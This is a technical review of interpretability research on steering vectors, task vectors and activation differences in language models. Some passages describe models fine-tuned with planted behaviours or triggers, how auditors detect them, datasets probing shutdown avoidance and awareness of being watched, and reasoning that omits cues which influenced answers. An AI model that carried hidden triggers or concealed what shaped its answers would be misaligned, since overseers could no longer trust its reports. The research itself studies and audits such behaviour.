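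Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined how it works in Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned the model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds a correction to one layer's output while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter could have added a different correction to every token. To see whether it did, they compared its corrections for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was moving activations along almost the same line whatever the text. (Taking absolute values hides whether some corrections pointed in opposite directions, in which case they would partly cancel in an average.)

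They then discarded the adapter and trained a single vector to do the same job. They added the vector at the last token before the answer in the risk task, and at the tokens of the code name in the tasks on cities and mathematical functions. The vector did as well as the adapter or better on tests of whether the model could use what it had learned in new ways. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses these representations for many purposes. Pushing the model towards one of them would therefore change its answers to many kinds of question. This would fit the second and fifth steps of the argument, in which a network reuses a general feature and a vector transfers as a result.

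However, retraining the vector for the same function with five random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the mean activation for the real concept minus that for its code name, which also worked in early layers. Several quite different vectors can therefore produce the same broad behaviour, so producing it is not a reason to single out any one of them as the model's representation of the concept.

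Vectors trained from different seeds may work more similarly than they appear to. Wang, Engels and colleagues started each vector in a random direction with length 1 and did not use weight decay to shrink it, so any part of the vector that later layers ignored could have survived training. If training adds the same component of length 1 to two random starting vectors, the cosine between the finished vectors is only about 0.5, because in thousands of dimensions the starting vectors are almost perpendicular to that component and to each other. The finished vectors would still work in the same way if later layers ignored the random parts. If the vectors instead produce the behaviour through different mechanisms, their average might not produce it at all. The published comparison does not distinguish these possibilities.

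A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the input. In another task, the model learned to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding the same vector at the end of every prompt produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but the model failed the broader test of reporting that it had such a trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues suspected that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token draws information from, so that any trigger in the prompt is picked up. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's queries, the part of the attention mechanism that is compared with earlier tokens to determine how much information to draw from each.

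How far a vector transfers depends on the behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and asked whether its code was secure. A single trained vector made it describe itself accurately in 87% of answers, compared with 85% for an adapter. The vectors for insecure code and for risky choices were nearly perpendicular, and each produced the self-description associated with the other in only 10–22% of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that models represent self-awareness separately in each domain. The transfer test is weak evidence for this, because a vector that makes a model call itself a risk-taker might not make it call its code insecure even if both descriptions rely on a shared feature for self-knowledge.

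Adding a constant vector to a model's activations does not seem to reproduce the effect of some fine-tuning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes an adapter of the smallest possible kind. Wherever it acts, it can write only along a single direction, but the amount varies from token to token. It recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Steering with fixed amounts of its directions gave inconclusive results, and noticeable effects required strengths more than 50 times normal activations. One possible reason is that each direction is needed for reasoning only at some tokens. A constant vector would then be a poor substitute for the adapter, even though the direction is consistent.

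### Constant shifts and general features

Averaging activation differences over unrelated text recovers changes that fine-tuning made on all text, but it can miss a general feature, which may be active only on inputs with the property it represents. Suppose one model adds a cake direction of length 1 to every activation, while another adds it with length 10 but only in text about baking, which is one passage in a thousand. Over ordinary text, the mean shift has length 1 in the first model and 0.01 in the second. If the rest of each passage's activation difference is random noise, typically of length 3, averaging over 10,000 passages leaves noise of about 0.03, three times the second model's signal. The second model responds to baking more strongly and more selectively, but its feature would be much harder to find this way.

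The medical models that Wang, Bau and Wallace trained may be an example of this. One of the biases was to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained each model on 1,500 questions that mentioned the relevant group and 500 that did not, for which the target was the ordinary answer. Even with no other data mixed in, the method of Minder and colleagues found almost no trace of the bias in unrelated text. Perhaps the 500 contrasting questions penalised the models for always leaning towards the biased answer. The models also trained only on the final answer rather than whole documents, which could have had the same effect.

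Szablewski and colleagues found a similar contrast when they applied a sparse autoencoder to 12 of their Gemma models. On unrelated prompts, only one model had more behaviour-related features than their estimate of noise. On military prompts that did not mention submarines, all five of the submarine models they tested exceeded that estimate. The estimate is rough because it relies on only seven control scores, but the result suggests that some planted behaviours are much easier to detect in the contexts that trigger them. An auditor who didn't already suspect a military theme would not know to try military prompts.

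Being able to read a planted behaviour easily from activations is not evidence that the model learned a general concept either. A model could memorise each cake document separately and still shift strongly towards cakes, because the documents share a topic and a format. Averaging the model differences would reveal the topic and discard the features for individual documents. Distinguishing memorisation from a general feature would require measuring how well model differences agree across new prompts that trigger the behaviour, compared with similar prompts that don't. None of these studies reports that measurement for models with the same behaviour and different training.

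Difficulty in reading a behaviour from a model's activations does not show that the model has memorised its training examples. Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each behaviour appeared on prompts that the models had not seen in training, so even the distilled students whose behaviours the activation oracles failed to identify had learned something that generalised to new prompts.

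## Why steering works for some behaviours and inputs but not others

Nobody deliberately trained models to show the behaviours that people usually want to steer, such as flattery or a preference for quick rewards, so no training record shows whether a model learned them as general features. Researchers can still measure how well the activation differences agree and how well steering works in the same model. These measurements bear on the last two steps of the argument about averages, which are that the mean is close to the individual differences and that a mean close to them also steers new inputs.

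### Measuring the effect on each input

Early tests of contrastive activation addition mostly reported a vector's average effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Most of their 40 datasets came from a collection of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written to test for traits such as political liberalism, interest in music and a desire to avoid being shut down. A typical question quotes a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset, used 10% to choose settings and tested it on the remaining 50%. Their main models were Llama 2 7B Chat, steered at layer 13, and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, steered at layer 21.

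The steerability of each test question is the slope of the gap between the two answers' scores, measured across seven steering strengths. For example, if the gap rises steadily from −3 at strength −1.5 to 3 at strength 1.5, the steerability is 2. An input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The distribution of steerability also differed between datasets. In the dataset that tests whether the model would accept a new goal that is no more or less dangerous than its current one, steering usually worked and the steerabilities formed a single cluster. In the dataset on preference for quick rewards, they formed two clusters, one on either side of the median. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster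 was negative, so one group of inputs was consistently anti-steerable and steering did not fail at random.

Tan and colleagues checked whether the choice of layer or the range of steering strengths could explain their results. When they tried every layer again on the datasets where steering worked worst, the layer they had already chosen was still the best for almost all of them. Changing the range of strengths made little difference to the overall pattern.

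Braun and colleagues found similar variation when they repeated the measurements on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. They counted an input as anti-steerable if adding the vector at strength 1 lowered the gap. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%.

### The answer token affects steerability

Tan and colleagues then looked for what the anti-steerable inputs had in common. The answer that shows the behaviour is always labelled A or B, and in many datasets it is also either Yes or No. Although they had assigned the labels at random so that each combination occurred equally often, steerability still depended on these tokens. On the dataset about neutral changes of goal, steering worked better when that answer was labelled B, while on one about the model's awareness of being a language model, it worked better when the label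 was A. Steering towards Yes generally worked better than steering towards No, with exceptions. These two factors explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but little in others.

Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias, which differs from a preference for one token. A model that always favours B starts with a larger gap when B is the matching answer, but this constant offset doesn't change the slope. Correcting a model's token preferences therefore doesn't remove steerability bias.

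The bias can survive in balanced data because the contributions of the two tokens cancel completely only if they are equally large. For example, if the difference between Yes and No adds 4 units along some direction when Yes is the matching answer, but −3 units when No is, the mean over a balanced dataset keeps half a unit that represents only Yes. Unequal contributions are plausible because the statements that call for a Yes are worded differently from those that call for a No. If that leftover dominated the steering vector, steering would raise the gap on one half of the inputs and lower it on the other, producing two clusters with opposite signs. Alternatively, the vector could represent the behaviour correctly while later layers respond more strongly to a push towards Yes, which would make the slopes unequal but still positive. Tan and colleagues did not test which of these happens.

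### Other models and changed prompts

The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both main models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between steerability in Llama 2 and in Qwen across the 40 datasets. Tan and colleagues later added two models from 2024, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and found high correlations between every pair of models. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, so most failures probably don't come from accidents in the training of one model. The cause may still lie in the models rather than the questions, because models trained on similar text may develop and lack the same general features.

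They also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, they built the vector from ordinary prompts and then told the model "You believe you are being watched by humans", or the opposite. Across datasets and prompt changes, steerability after the change correlated strongly with steerability before it (0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen), although it was lower on average and a few behaviours fell well below the trend. So a behaviour that steers well usually still does after a modest change of prompt. This is an easy test, though, because the questions and the answer format stay the same.

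Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompt settings if the unsteered model behaved similarly in both. The correlation between difference in behaviour and success of transfer was only −0.26 for Llama 2 and −0.46 for Qwen. Difference in behaviour was more strongly correlated with how similar the vectors built in the two settings were (−0.63 and −0.86), with larger differences going with less similar vectors. This is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do. It also suggests that the best direction depends partly on the model's starting state.

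### Directional agreement as a predictor

Braun and colleagues tested whether the activations used to build a steering vector could predict how well it would work. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Across behaviours, higher directional agreement and a higher separability index d′ were each associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The two measures correlate, so they are not independent evidence.

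The lengths of the differences were less informative. Differences tended to be longer for behaviours that steered well, but after Braun divided each behaviour's lengths by their average, the distributions were similar for behaviours that were easy and hard to steer. He concludes that steering fails mainly because the differences point in inconsistent directions, not because their lengths vary so much that they would need different steering strengths.

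Braun notes that these are correlations. Agreement and steering success could both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour, and he knew of no way to test this by controlling that representation directly.

### An easy behaviour and a hard one

Braun ranked the 36 behaviours by steerability, which lets us compare the top and bottom of the list. The implied agreement in the table is one divided by the ratio in the first row, which is exact if all the differences are equally long. The ranges reflect different types of training prompt.

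| | Easiest behaviours | Hardest behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of a difference relative to the steering vector | about 2 | more than 4 |
| Implied directional agreement | about 0.5 | below 0.25 |
| Average rise in the gap | 2.12 to 3.15 | below zero for some prompt types |
| Anti-steerable inputs | 9.5% to 22.5% | around half |
| Cosine between small-sample vectors and the full vector | 0.90 ± 0.09 (ranked 1st) | 0.19 ± 0.65 (ranked 34th) |

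The last row compares the full vector with vectors from small random samples, apparently of ten pairs each. If the remainders were noise spread over thousands of dimensions, we would expect a cosine of about 0.88 for the easy behaviour and 0.63 for the hard one, with little variation between samples. The easy behaviour fits this well. For the hard one, the average is much too low and the standard deviation is 0.65, compared with about 0.016 for the cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Such a large spread is possible only if many samples give vectors near the same line as the full vector, with some pointing the opposite way.

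The activation differences for the hard behaviour must therefore lie largely along one or two lines, with a sign that varies from pair to pair. The answer token is an obvious candidate for the cause, because subtracting the No activation from the Yes activation gives the reverse of subtracting Yes from No. A small majority of Yes or No answers in the sample would then determine which way the vector points.

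The behaviour ranked 32nd for steerability, near the bottom of the list, is a counterexample. Vectors from small samples matched its full vector as closely as they did for the behaviour ranked first (0.90 ± 0.08). Its activation differences clearly share a direction, but adding that direction has little effect on the model's answers. Perhaps later layers barely use the direction, or perhaps all the pairs share some other feature and the direction represents that instead of the behaviour.

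### Seven types of training prompt

If low agreement itself caused steering to fail, raising agreement should improve steering. One experiment by Braun and colleagues comes close to testing this, although that was not its purpose. They compared the standard training prompt, a question followed by one of the two answers, with six alternatives that added an instruction, five worked examples, or both. For the dataset on interest in music, for example, one instruction told the model to respond as someone who deeply appreciates music, and the other as someone who has no interest in it. In some of the alternatives, they left out the final answer and recorded the activation just before the model would give one.

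Instructions and examples in the prompt made the activation differences agree much more with each other, but steering hardly improved. With an instruction and no final answer, vectors from small samples had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the full vector for all 36 behaviours. No prompt type clearly outperformed the others at steering, and the share of anti-steerable inputs was between 29% and 43% for all seven prompt types.

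Agreement is higher because every pair contrasts the same two instructions, so the differences share whatever distinguishes one instruction from the other, regardless of how the model handles each question. Directional agreement can therefore predict steering success when researchers compare behaviours using one kind of prompt, but rewriting the prompts to increase agreement won't necessarily improve steering. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that testing all the vectors on the standard type of question may have favoured vectors built from that type and hidden a benefit of the others.

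For the same behaviour, the seven types of prompt also produced vectors with quite different directions, with cosines between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet a behaviour that was easy to steer with one vector tended to be easy to steer with the others. One possible reason is that the vectors share a useful component and differ only in components that later layers ignore, as may also be the case for vectors trained from different random seeds.

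The shared component can't be the whole explanation, because vectors that worked only through it would help and harm the same inputs. Braun found that different vectors' effects were much less consistent on individual inputs than on whole datasets. The effects of the vector built from five worked examples on individual inputs even correlated negatively with those of vectors from many other prompt types. The vectors therefore probably work partly in different ways. Braun points out that producing an answer token and producing the token after it require different computations, and whether a prompt includes a final answer determines which of the two is recorded. A vector from another type of prompt may steer an anti-steerable input correctly, so the model doesn't necessarily represent that input in an unusual way.

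### Steering newer models to mention what influenced them

Llama 2, released in 2023, answered each of these questions with a single token. Many newer models write out a chain of thought (their reasoning in words) before answering, but they don't always mention what influenced them. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by steering Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 9B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with an added cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. For their main steering vector, they averaged activations over responses that mentioned the cue and subtracted the average over responses that did not.

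The questions came from three standard tests: MMLU (general academic knowledge), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In Gemma 3 12B, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. In the two smaller models, the change was close to zero on nearly every test. Reversals were common here too. On GPQA, steering caused 22% of the 12B model's responses to start mentioning the professor and 16% to stop, compared with 29% and 3% on MMLU.

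Similarity between the steering vectors was neither sufficient nor necessary for steering to work. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors for Qwen from the three tests, and these had cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.46 with one another, far above chance, but steering had almost no effect on two of the tests. In Gemma 3 12B, the BBH vector had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the MMLU vector but still made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU.

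These cosines compare whole steering vectors, whereas directional agreement compares individual differences with their mean, so the results do not contradict the correlation that Braun and colleagues found. Some of the failures may also have come from a poor choice of layer. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer for each setting by how well a probe could detect mentions of the cue, which led them to steer the 12B model at layer 3 for BBH and layer 10 for MMLU. They acknowledge that this method was weak.

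Probe accuracy did not predict how well steering worked either. Among four kinds of cue on GPQA, the one that probes detected best in the 12B model (AUROC 0.66) had the smallest steering effect, 1 percentage point, while another with an AUROC of 0.64 had an effect of 18 points. This is a weak test because the probes were similar in accuracy and close to chance.

A vector's effect depended much more on the test it was applied to than on the test it was built from. When a vector was moved to a new test, its effect there had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the new test's own vector, but only 0.22 with its effect on its original test. The first figure is too high, because both effects depend on the same test questions and the same unsteered responses. Splitting the questions in half to remove this overlap lowered it to 0.75, partly because smaller samples are noisier. In Qwen, vectors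 from BBH and MMLU had no benefit on their own tests but increased mentions of the cue on GPQA. A steering vector can therefore fail on the data used to build it and still work on other data.

### Does failure mean that the model has no general feature?

Steering may work poorly for a behaviour because the model has no general feature for it and handles each question separately. We can rule out a pure version of this explanation for most of the 36 behaviours, because their vectors had nearly stopped changing direction by 150 pairs, which would not happen if the differences had no shared part. The explanation also fits badly with the behaviour ranked 34th, whose differences lie largely along one or two lines, because handling each question separately would scatter them more widely. A model could still have a weak general feature alongside many example-specific ones, but neither Tan and colleagues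 nor Braun and colleagues measured this.

Braun favours the explanation that some behaviours are represented nonlinearly, so the right direction depends on the input. The rotating features in networks that learn modular addition are a clear example, because they are general but no constant vector can steer them. If this explanation is right, vectors should differ between settings in which the model starts from different states, as Tan and colleagues found. A method that adapts the direction to each input should also succeed where the mean vector fails, but neither study tested this.

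A dataset could also mix several behaviours that the model represents separately. In that case, splitting it into the right groups should raise agreement within each group. Such a mixture could explain the two clusters of steerability, but so could answer tokens. Braun found that the distribution of difference lengths had a single peak for every behaviour, and he takes this as evidence that complicated distributions do not cause poor steering. But length does not depend on direction, so two behaviours with opposite representations could have differences of the same length.

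Steering may have little effect on some behaviours because the model already shows them strongly, but this can't explain the separate cluster of inputs with clearly negative slopes. Raising the gap from 4.6 to 5.6 increases the probability only from 0.99 to 0.996, but both studies measured the gap itself, which has no such ceiling. The model's later layers could still limit the gap, but then subtracting the vector should work even if adding it does not. The slope over positive and negative strengths would fall to about half its usual size and stay positive. Such a limit might explain why the behaviour ranked 32nd responds so little to a consistent direction. Comparing steerability with the unsteered gap would help to settle this, but neither study reports that comparison.

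The evidence is most direct for the answer format, since Tan and colleagues showed that the answer token explains much of the variation in some datasets. The format can also make a perfectly general feature look inconsistent. Suppose every activation difference combines the same behaviour component, of length 1, with a perpendicular answer component, of length 4, that reverses direction when the matching answer is No instead of Yes. In a balanced dataset, the answer components cancel, so the mean is exactly the behaviour component. But each difference is √17, or about 4.1, times as long as the mean, and its directional agreement with the mean is only 0.24, about what Braun's measurements imply for the hardest behaviours.

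The steering vector in this example would be correct despite the low agreement. The answer format therefore explains failed steering only if some of the token's contribution remains in the vector or if later layers respond unequally to the two tokens. To check how much of the disagreement comes from the format, researchers could measure the cosines between differences separately for pairs whose matching answer is Yes and those whose matching answer is No. If the differences agree within each group but the mean of the two group averages still fails to steer, the format can't be the only problem. If they disagree within the groups, the model may represent the behaviour nonlinearly, as several behaviours, or through features specific to individual questions.

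## Averaged vectors compared with individual and trained vectors

Directional agreement and steering success both describe the mean vector, so they can't show whether averaging causes steering to fail. Comparing the mean with vectors made in other ways tests this more directly. If averaging discards information that the model needs, the mean should steer worse than vectors that come from a single example, are trained to produce the behaviour, or change with each input.

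These comparisons support different conclusions. A trained vector is still constant, because the model receives the same vector whatever the input. If it beats the mean difference, a better constant vector existed and the extraction method missed it. Showing that no constant vector is enough would require vectors that change with the input to beat the best constant vector researchers can find, not just the mean difference.

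### Task vectors in simple tasks

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", it should continue with "light". The activation at the last arrow in a middle layer contains information about the task. Copying it to the arrow in a prompt without examples, such as "big →", often makes the model give the opposite of "big". Researchers call this activation a task vector, and *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) notes that they typically average it over several prompts for the same task. A task vector is a whole activation rather than a difference between activations, so one taken from a single prompt may also contain traces of that prompt's examples and last word.

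Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, tested whether averaging task vectors damages the information they carry about the task. Their ten tasks included giving the next letter of the alphabet and the last item of a list. For each task, they recorded vectors from 100 prompts, each containing 15 examples by default. They mostly used a 7-billion-parameter model designed for writing code. The mean vector consistently gave higher accuracy than the individual vectors.

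This result is consistent with each individual vector being a shared part plus noise. If averaging discarded something important, we would expect the opposite. But the individual vectors came from other prompts, not from the inputs the model had to answer, so the result shows only that what one prompt adds to the shared part doesn't help on another. An input might still benefit from a vector made specifically for it.

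The advantage of the mean also depends on the layer. Jiang and colleagues divided the spread of the vectors within each task by the distance between tasks. This ratio falls through the early layers, as the model infers the task from the examples, and rises in later layers, as it applies the task to the last word and computes an answer. The mean vector worked best around the layer where the ratio was lowest. In later layers, the differences between prompts presumably include their answers, which averaging would remove.

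### Why more examples give a better task vector

Jiang and colleagues separate the error in a single task vector into two parts. Let hᵢ(K) be the vector from prompt i with K examples, μ(K) the mean over all such prompts, and μ(∞) the mean that would result from an unlimited number of examples. Then

hᵢ(K) = μ(∞) + [μ(K) − μ(∞)] + [hᵢ(K) − μ(K)]

The first bracket is the bias, which all prompts with K examples share. The second is one prompt's deviation from the mean, and its average squared length is the variance.

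Adding examples to each prompt reduces both bias and variance, as a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which one token draws information from others) shows. In this model, the activation at the last position is a weighted average of contributions from the K examples and from the query, the word the model has to answer. If all the weights are equal and the examples are independent, the average over K examples has 1/K of the variance of a single example. The query's weight is then 1/(K + 1), so the bias towards what the model would have done without examples falls from a half with one example to a sixteenth with 15. Jiang and colleagues proved that bias and variance both fall in proportion to 1/K in the simplified model, and they measured roughly the same rates in a real model.

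The variance is a squared length, so the typical deviation falls only in proportion to 1/√K. Going from 4 to 16 examples should cut the bias to about a quarter but the typical deviation only to half. In long prompts, most of the error in a single vector is therefore deviation, which averaging over prompts can remove. Averaging over prompts with only one or two examples each does not remove the bias, however many prompts there are.

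### Mappings that run in both directions

Jiang and colleagues chose simple, one-directional rules as their tasks. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked which rules a task vector can express. They propose that the model treats an inserted task vector as one additional example, a weighted combination of the original examples.

In their simplified model, having only one example severely limits the possible answers. An example with input x and output y contributes the matrix yxᵀ to an estimate of the rule, and the model multiplies this estimate by the new input to get its answer. Several examples add up to a matrix that can map different inputs to outputs in different directions. But if the task vector acts as a single example with input p and output q, the estimate is qpᵀ, and the answer to any input x is q multiplied by the number p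 · x, so every answer lies along q.

Suppose a task switches letters between lower case and capitals. For each pair, the model has to turn x into y and y into x. Both answers lie along q, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule twice has to return the original, so c² = 1 and y is either x or −x. The only exchanges a single example can express are therefore copying and negation.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, with ten examples per prompt. The table compares accuracy on the two-way tasks with the accuracy of task vectors on each direction separately.

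| Task | Prompt with examples, two-way | Task vector, two-way | Task vector, one direction at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and capitals | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.91 and 0.99 |
| Singular and plural | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| English and Italian | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.78 and 0.74 |
| English and French | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.84 and 0.70 |
| Present and past tense | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.91 and 0.96 |
| Antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 | – |
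| Copying | 1.00 | 0.98 | – |

The letters give the clearest result. The model performs perfectly with examples in the prompt, but with the task vector it produces the right letter and gets the case right only about as often as chance. French and the past tense are weaker tests, because the model got only about half of the answers right even with examples. Copying and antonyms are the exceptions, and Dong and colleagues link them to the cases y = x and y = −x. A simpler explanation is that both tasks use one rule for every word, so the model doesn't have to identify which of two groups a word belongs to.

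Dong and colleagues tested whether several task vectors work better than one. They recorded each vector from a different prompt and inserted one at each arrow of a prompt that also contained real examples. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, with four examples, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% without any task vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with one at every arrow. With a single example, the figures were 44.8%, 60.4% and 61.8%. The additional vectors raised accuracy by only one or two points, about as much as the results varied between repeated trials.

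This limit applies to vectors that the model treats as a single example. Another constant vector might activate a general feature for switching case, which later layers could apply to both uppercase and lowercase letters. Dong and colleagues did not train a vector to test this.

### Facts stored as vectors

Adding a constant vector may also not be enough when a text's effect depends on the question that follows it. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) stored users' statements as steering vectors and added them back in later conversations without the statements. To store "My dog's name is Pepper", for example, Jumle ran the model on three ordinary follow-up messages, with and without the statement before them, and averaged the activation differences over the tokens of each message. In a new conversation, the system added the stored vector at three late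 layers whenever the topic was similar enough.

Jumle tested 12 facts on two Qwen 3.5 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The test requests needed the fact without asking for it, such as writing a birthday message to the user's sister. At the best strength, the smaller model used the fact correctly in a coherent reply 15% of the time and the larger one 12%. When the prompt stated the fact, the rates were 96% and 98%. Doubling the strength made the models produce the stored word without using it, mostly by repeating it in loops. A typical reply to "What's my dog's name?" began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

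Jumle says this happens because the vector is fixed before the question arrives. When the statement is in the prompt, the model can use attention to retrieve whatever is relevant to the current question. We can write the statement's effect on question q as c + e(q), where c is the same for every question. The stored vector keeps c, but averaging removes e(q). For a vegetarian, c is useful because nearly every question about food needs the same push. A dog's name matters at only one point in the answers to a few questions, so the averaged vector pushes the model to say "Pepper" everywhere.

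Two measurements support this account. When Jumle translated the stored vectors into tokens, the word for the fact was among the ten most likely only in the last sixth of the network. Halfway through, its median rank was about 70,000 in a vocabulary of 248,000. In a separate experiment on two small models, Jumle compared a prompt that named the dog Pepper with one that named it Rocky. Copying the activation at the name from one prompt to the other switched the answer completely, but copying the activation at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The models therefore read the answer from where the user stated it, and differences recorded at other tokens don't contain the name in a form that the models can look up.

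The stored vectors preserved broad preferences better, though not well. Jumle scored replies from −1 to 1 by whether their recommendations suited the user. At moderate strength, the vectors raised the average score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, whereas putting the same statement in the prompt raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At twice that strength, the language model used as the main judge rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent. The claim that preferences transfer failed Jumle's preregistered test, although it passed when three models from other families judged the replies by majority vote.

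The effect of a stored preference also depended on which activations Jumle subtracted. For "I can't stand jazz music", subtracting the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan" produced a vector that steered replies away from jazz. Subtracting the average for similar statements about rock, classical and other music produced one that steered replies towards jazz, and the larger model recommended Miles Davis when asked for music to cook to. The first subtraction cancels the topic and leaves the attitude, whereas the second does the reverse. Averaging more examples would not correct this kind of reversal, because it occurs in every difference.

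Jumle calls the explanation an interpretation, not a proof, and the study covers only 41 statements. It also doesn't compare the stored vectors with a constant vector trained to convey the same fact, so it can't show whether the problem comes from how the stored vectors were made or from using a constant vector at all.

### Training the constant directly

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one vector per layer by gradient descent on examples of the desired output, keeping the model's weights fixed. They added the layer's vector to the activation of every token, whatever the input. They compared these trained vectors with three kinds of extracted vector: the mean difference, the direction in which the differences vary most, and the task vector. They chose each vector's strength using 200 instructions and tested it on another 800.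 The table gives average scores for how well 18 models followed nine behaviours.

| Behaviours | Trained shift | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, such as answering in a given language | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Transformations, such as returning the last word of the input | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Both columns use constant vectors, so the gap is due to how the vectors were extracted. The mean is the best constant only in that it lies closest to the recorded differences, whereas training adjusts the vector according to its effect on the output. Together with the results on task vectors, this suggests that more is lost by using recorded activations to choose what to add than by averaging them, since the mean beat the individual vectors that went into it.

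Gröger and colleagues' results for arbitrary rules also bear on Jumle's facts. Nothing in the model's original training determines which answer belongs to which word in the lookup table, yet the model answered about as well with the trained shift as with an adapter that could treat each input differently. A set of constants can therefore store particular facts, although this task was easier than Jumle's because every input called for a lookup in the same format. The success of a constant vector also doesn't prove that it represents a general feature, because training can evidently put a table's separate entries into vectors that later layers can use.

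In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for in-context tasks. Task vectors that they trained directly were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at arbitrary layers and positions. The researchers also found that later layers mostly rotate a vector added at an early layer towards directions that favour the relevant answers. An early vector can therefore work well without resembling the activations that directly produce those answers.

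Gröger and colleagues also measured how precise the direction has to be. The trained shifts kept at least 90% of their effect when rotated by up to 34 degrees and half of it at up to 50 degrees (a cosine of about 0.64 with the original). Rotating them towards the shift for another trait halved the effect at only 26 degrees. An extracted vector can therefore fail even if its cosine with a good one is fairly high, especially if the difference between them represents another behaviour.

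They then trained the same behaviour from different random seeds and tested points on the straight line between the resulting shifts. Even the worst point kept a median of 99% of the effect. Averaging trained vectors therefore did little harm for these behaviours. Wang, Engels and colleagues, whose vectors from different seeds had low cosine similarity, had left open whether it would. The vectors apparently did not rely on mechanisms that cancel or interfere when combined.

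The extraction method also affects which tasks a vector works on. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of turning examples into a constant steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat. A function vector combines the average outputs of the few attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contribute most to a task. An in-context vector is built from differences in activations between contrasting examples, without searching for the responsible heads. Function vectors were better at precise tasks such as naming a country's capital, but they steered the model away from the intended behaviour when the task was to continue a negative sentence positively. In-context vectors did better on that task, although their effect varied greatly with the examples used to build them. Function vectors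 tended to work well on tasks where a few heads had a large effect, so a poor result may only mean that the relevant computation happened outside the selected heads.

### AxBench's ranking

Traits and arbitrary rules are a small sample of what people might want to steer. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods on 500 concepts, many quite specific, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. A language model gave each steered answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a very low rating on any one of them lowers it sharply.

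| Method | Average score, 0–2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations that varies with the input | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, an adapter on the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector, a trained constant | 0.026 |

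ReFT-r1 learns one direction that has to both detect the concept and help the model write about it. It steers as the difference-of-means method does, by adding its direction at a fixed strength. It scored more than twice as high, so here too the difference-of-means method lost a good deal of performance in extracting the direction. The training data may have contributed to the loss, because GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote those that did not. The difference of means therefore probably includes a difference in writing style.

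The probe's low ranking supports the distinction between directions for classifying and directions for steering. On new text, the probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means (AUROC 0.940 versus 0.942), but its steering score was less than half as high.

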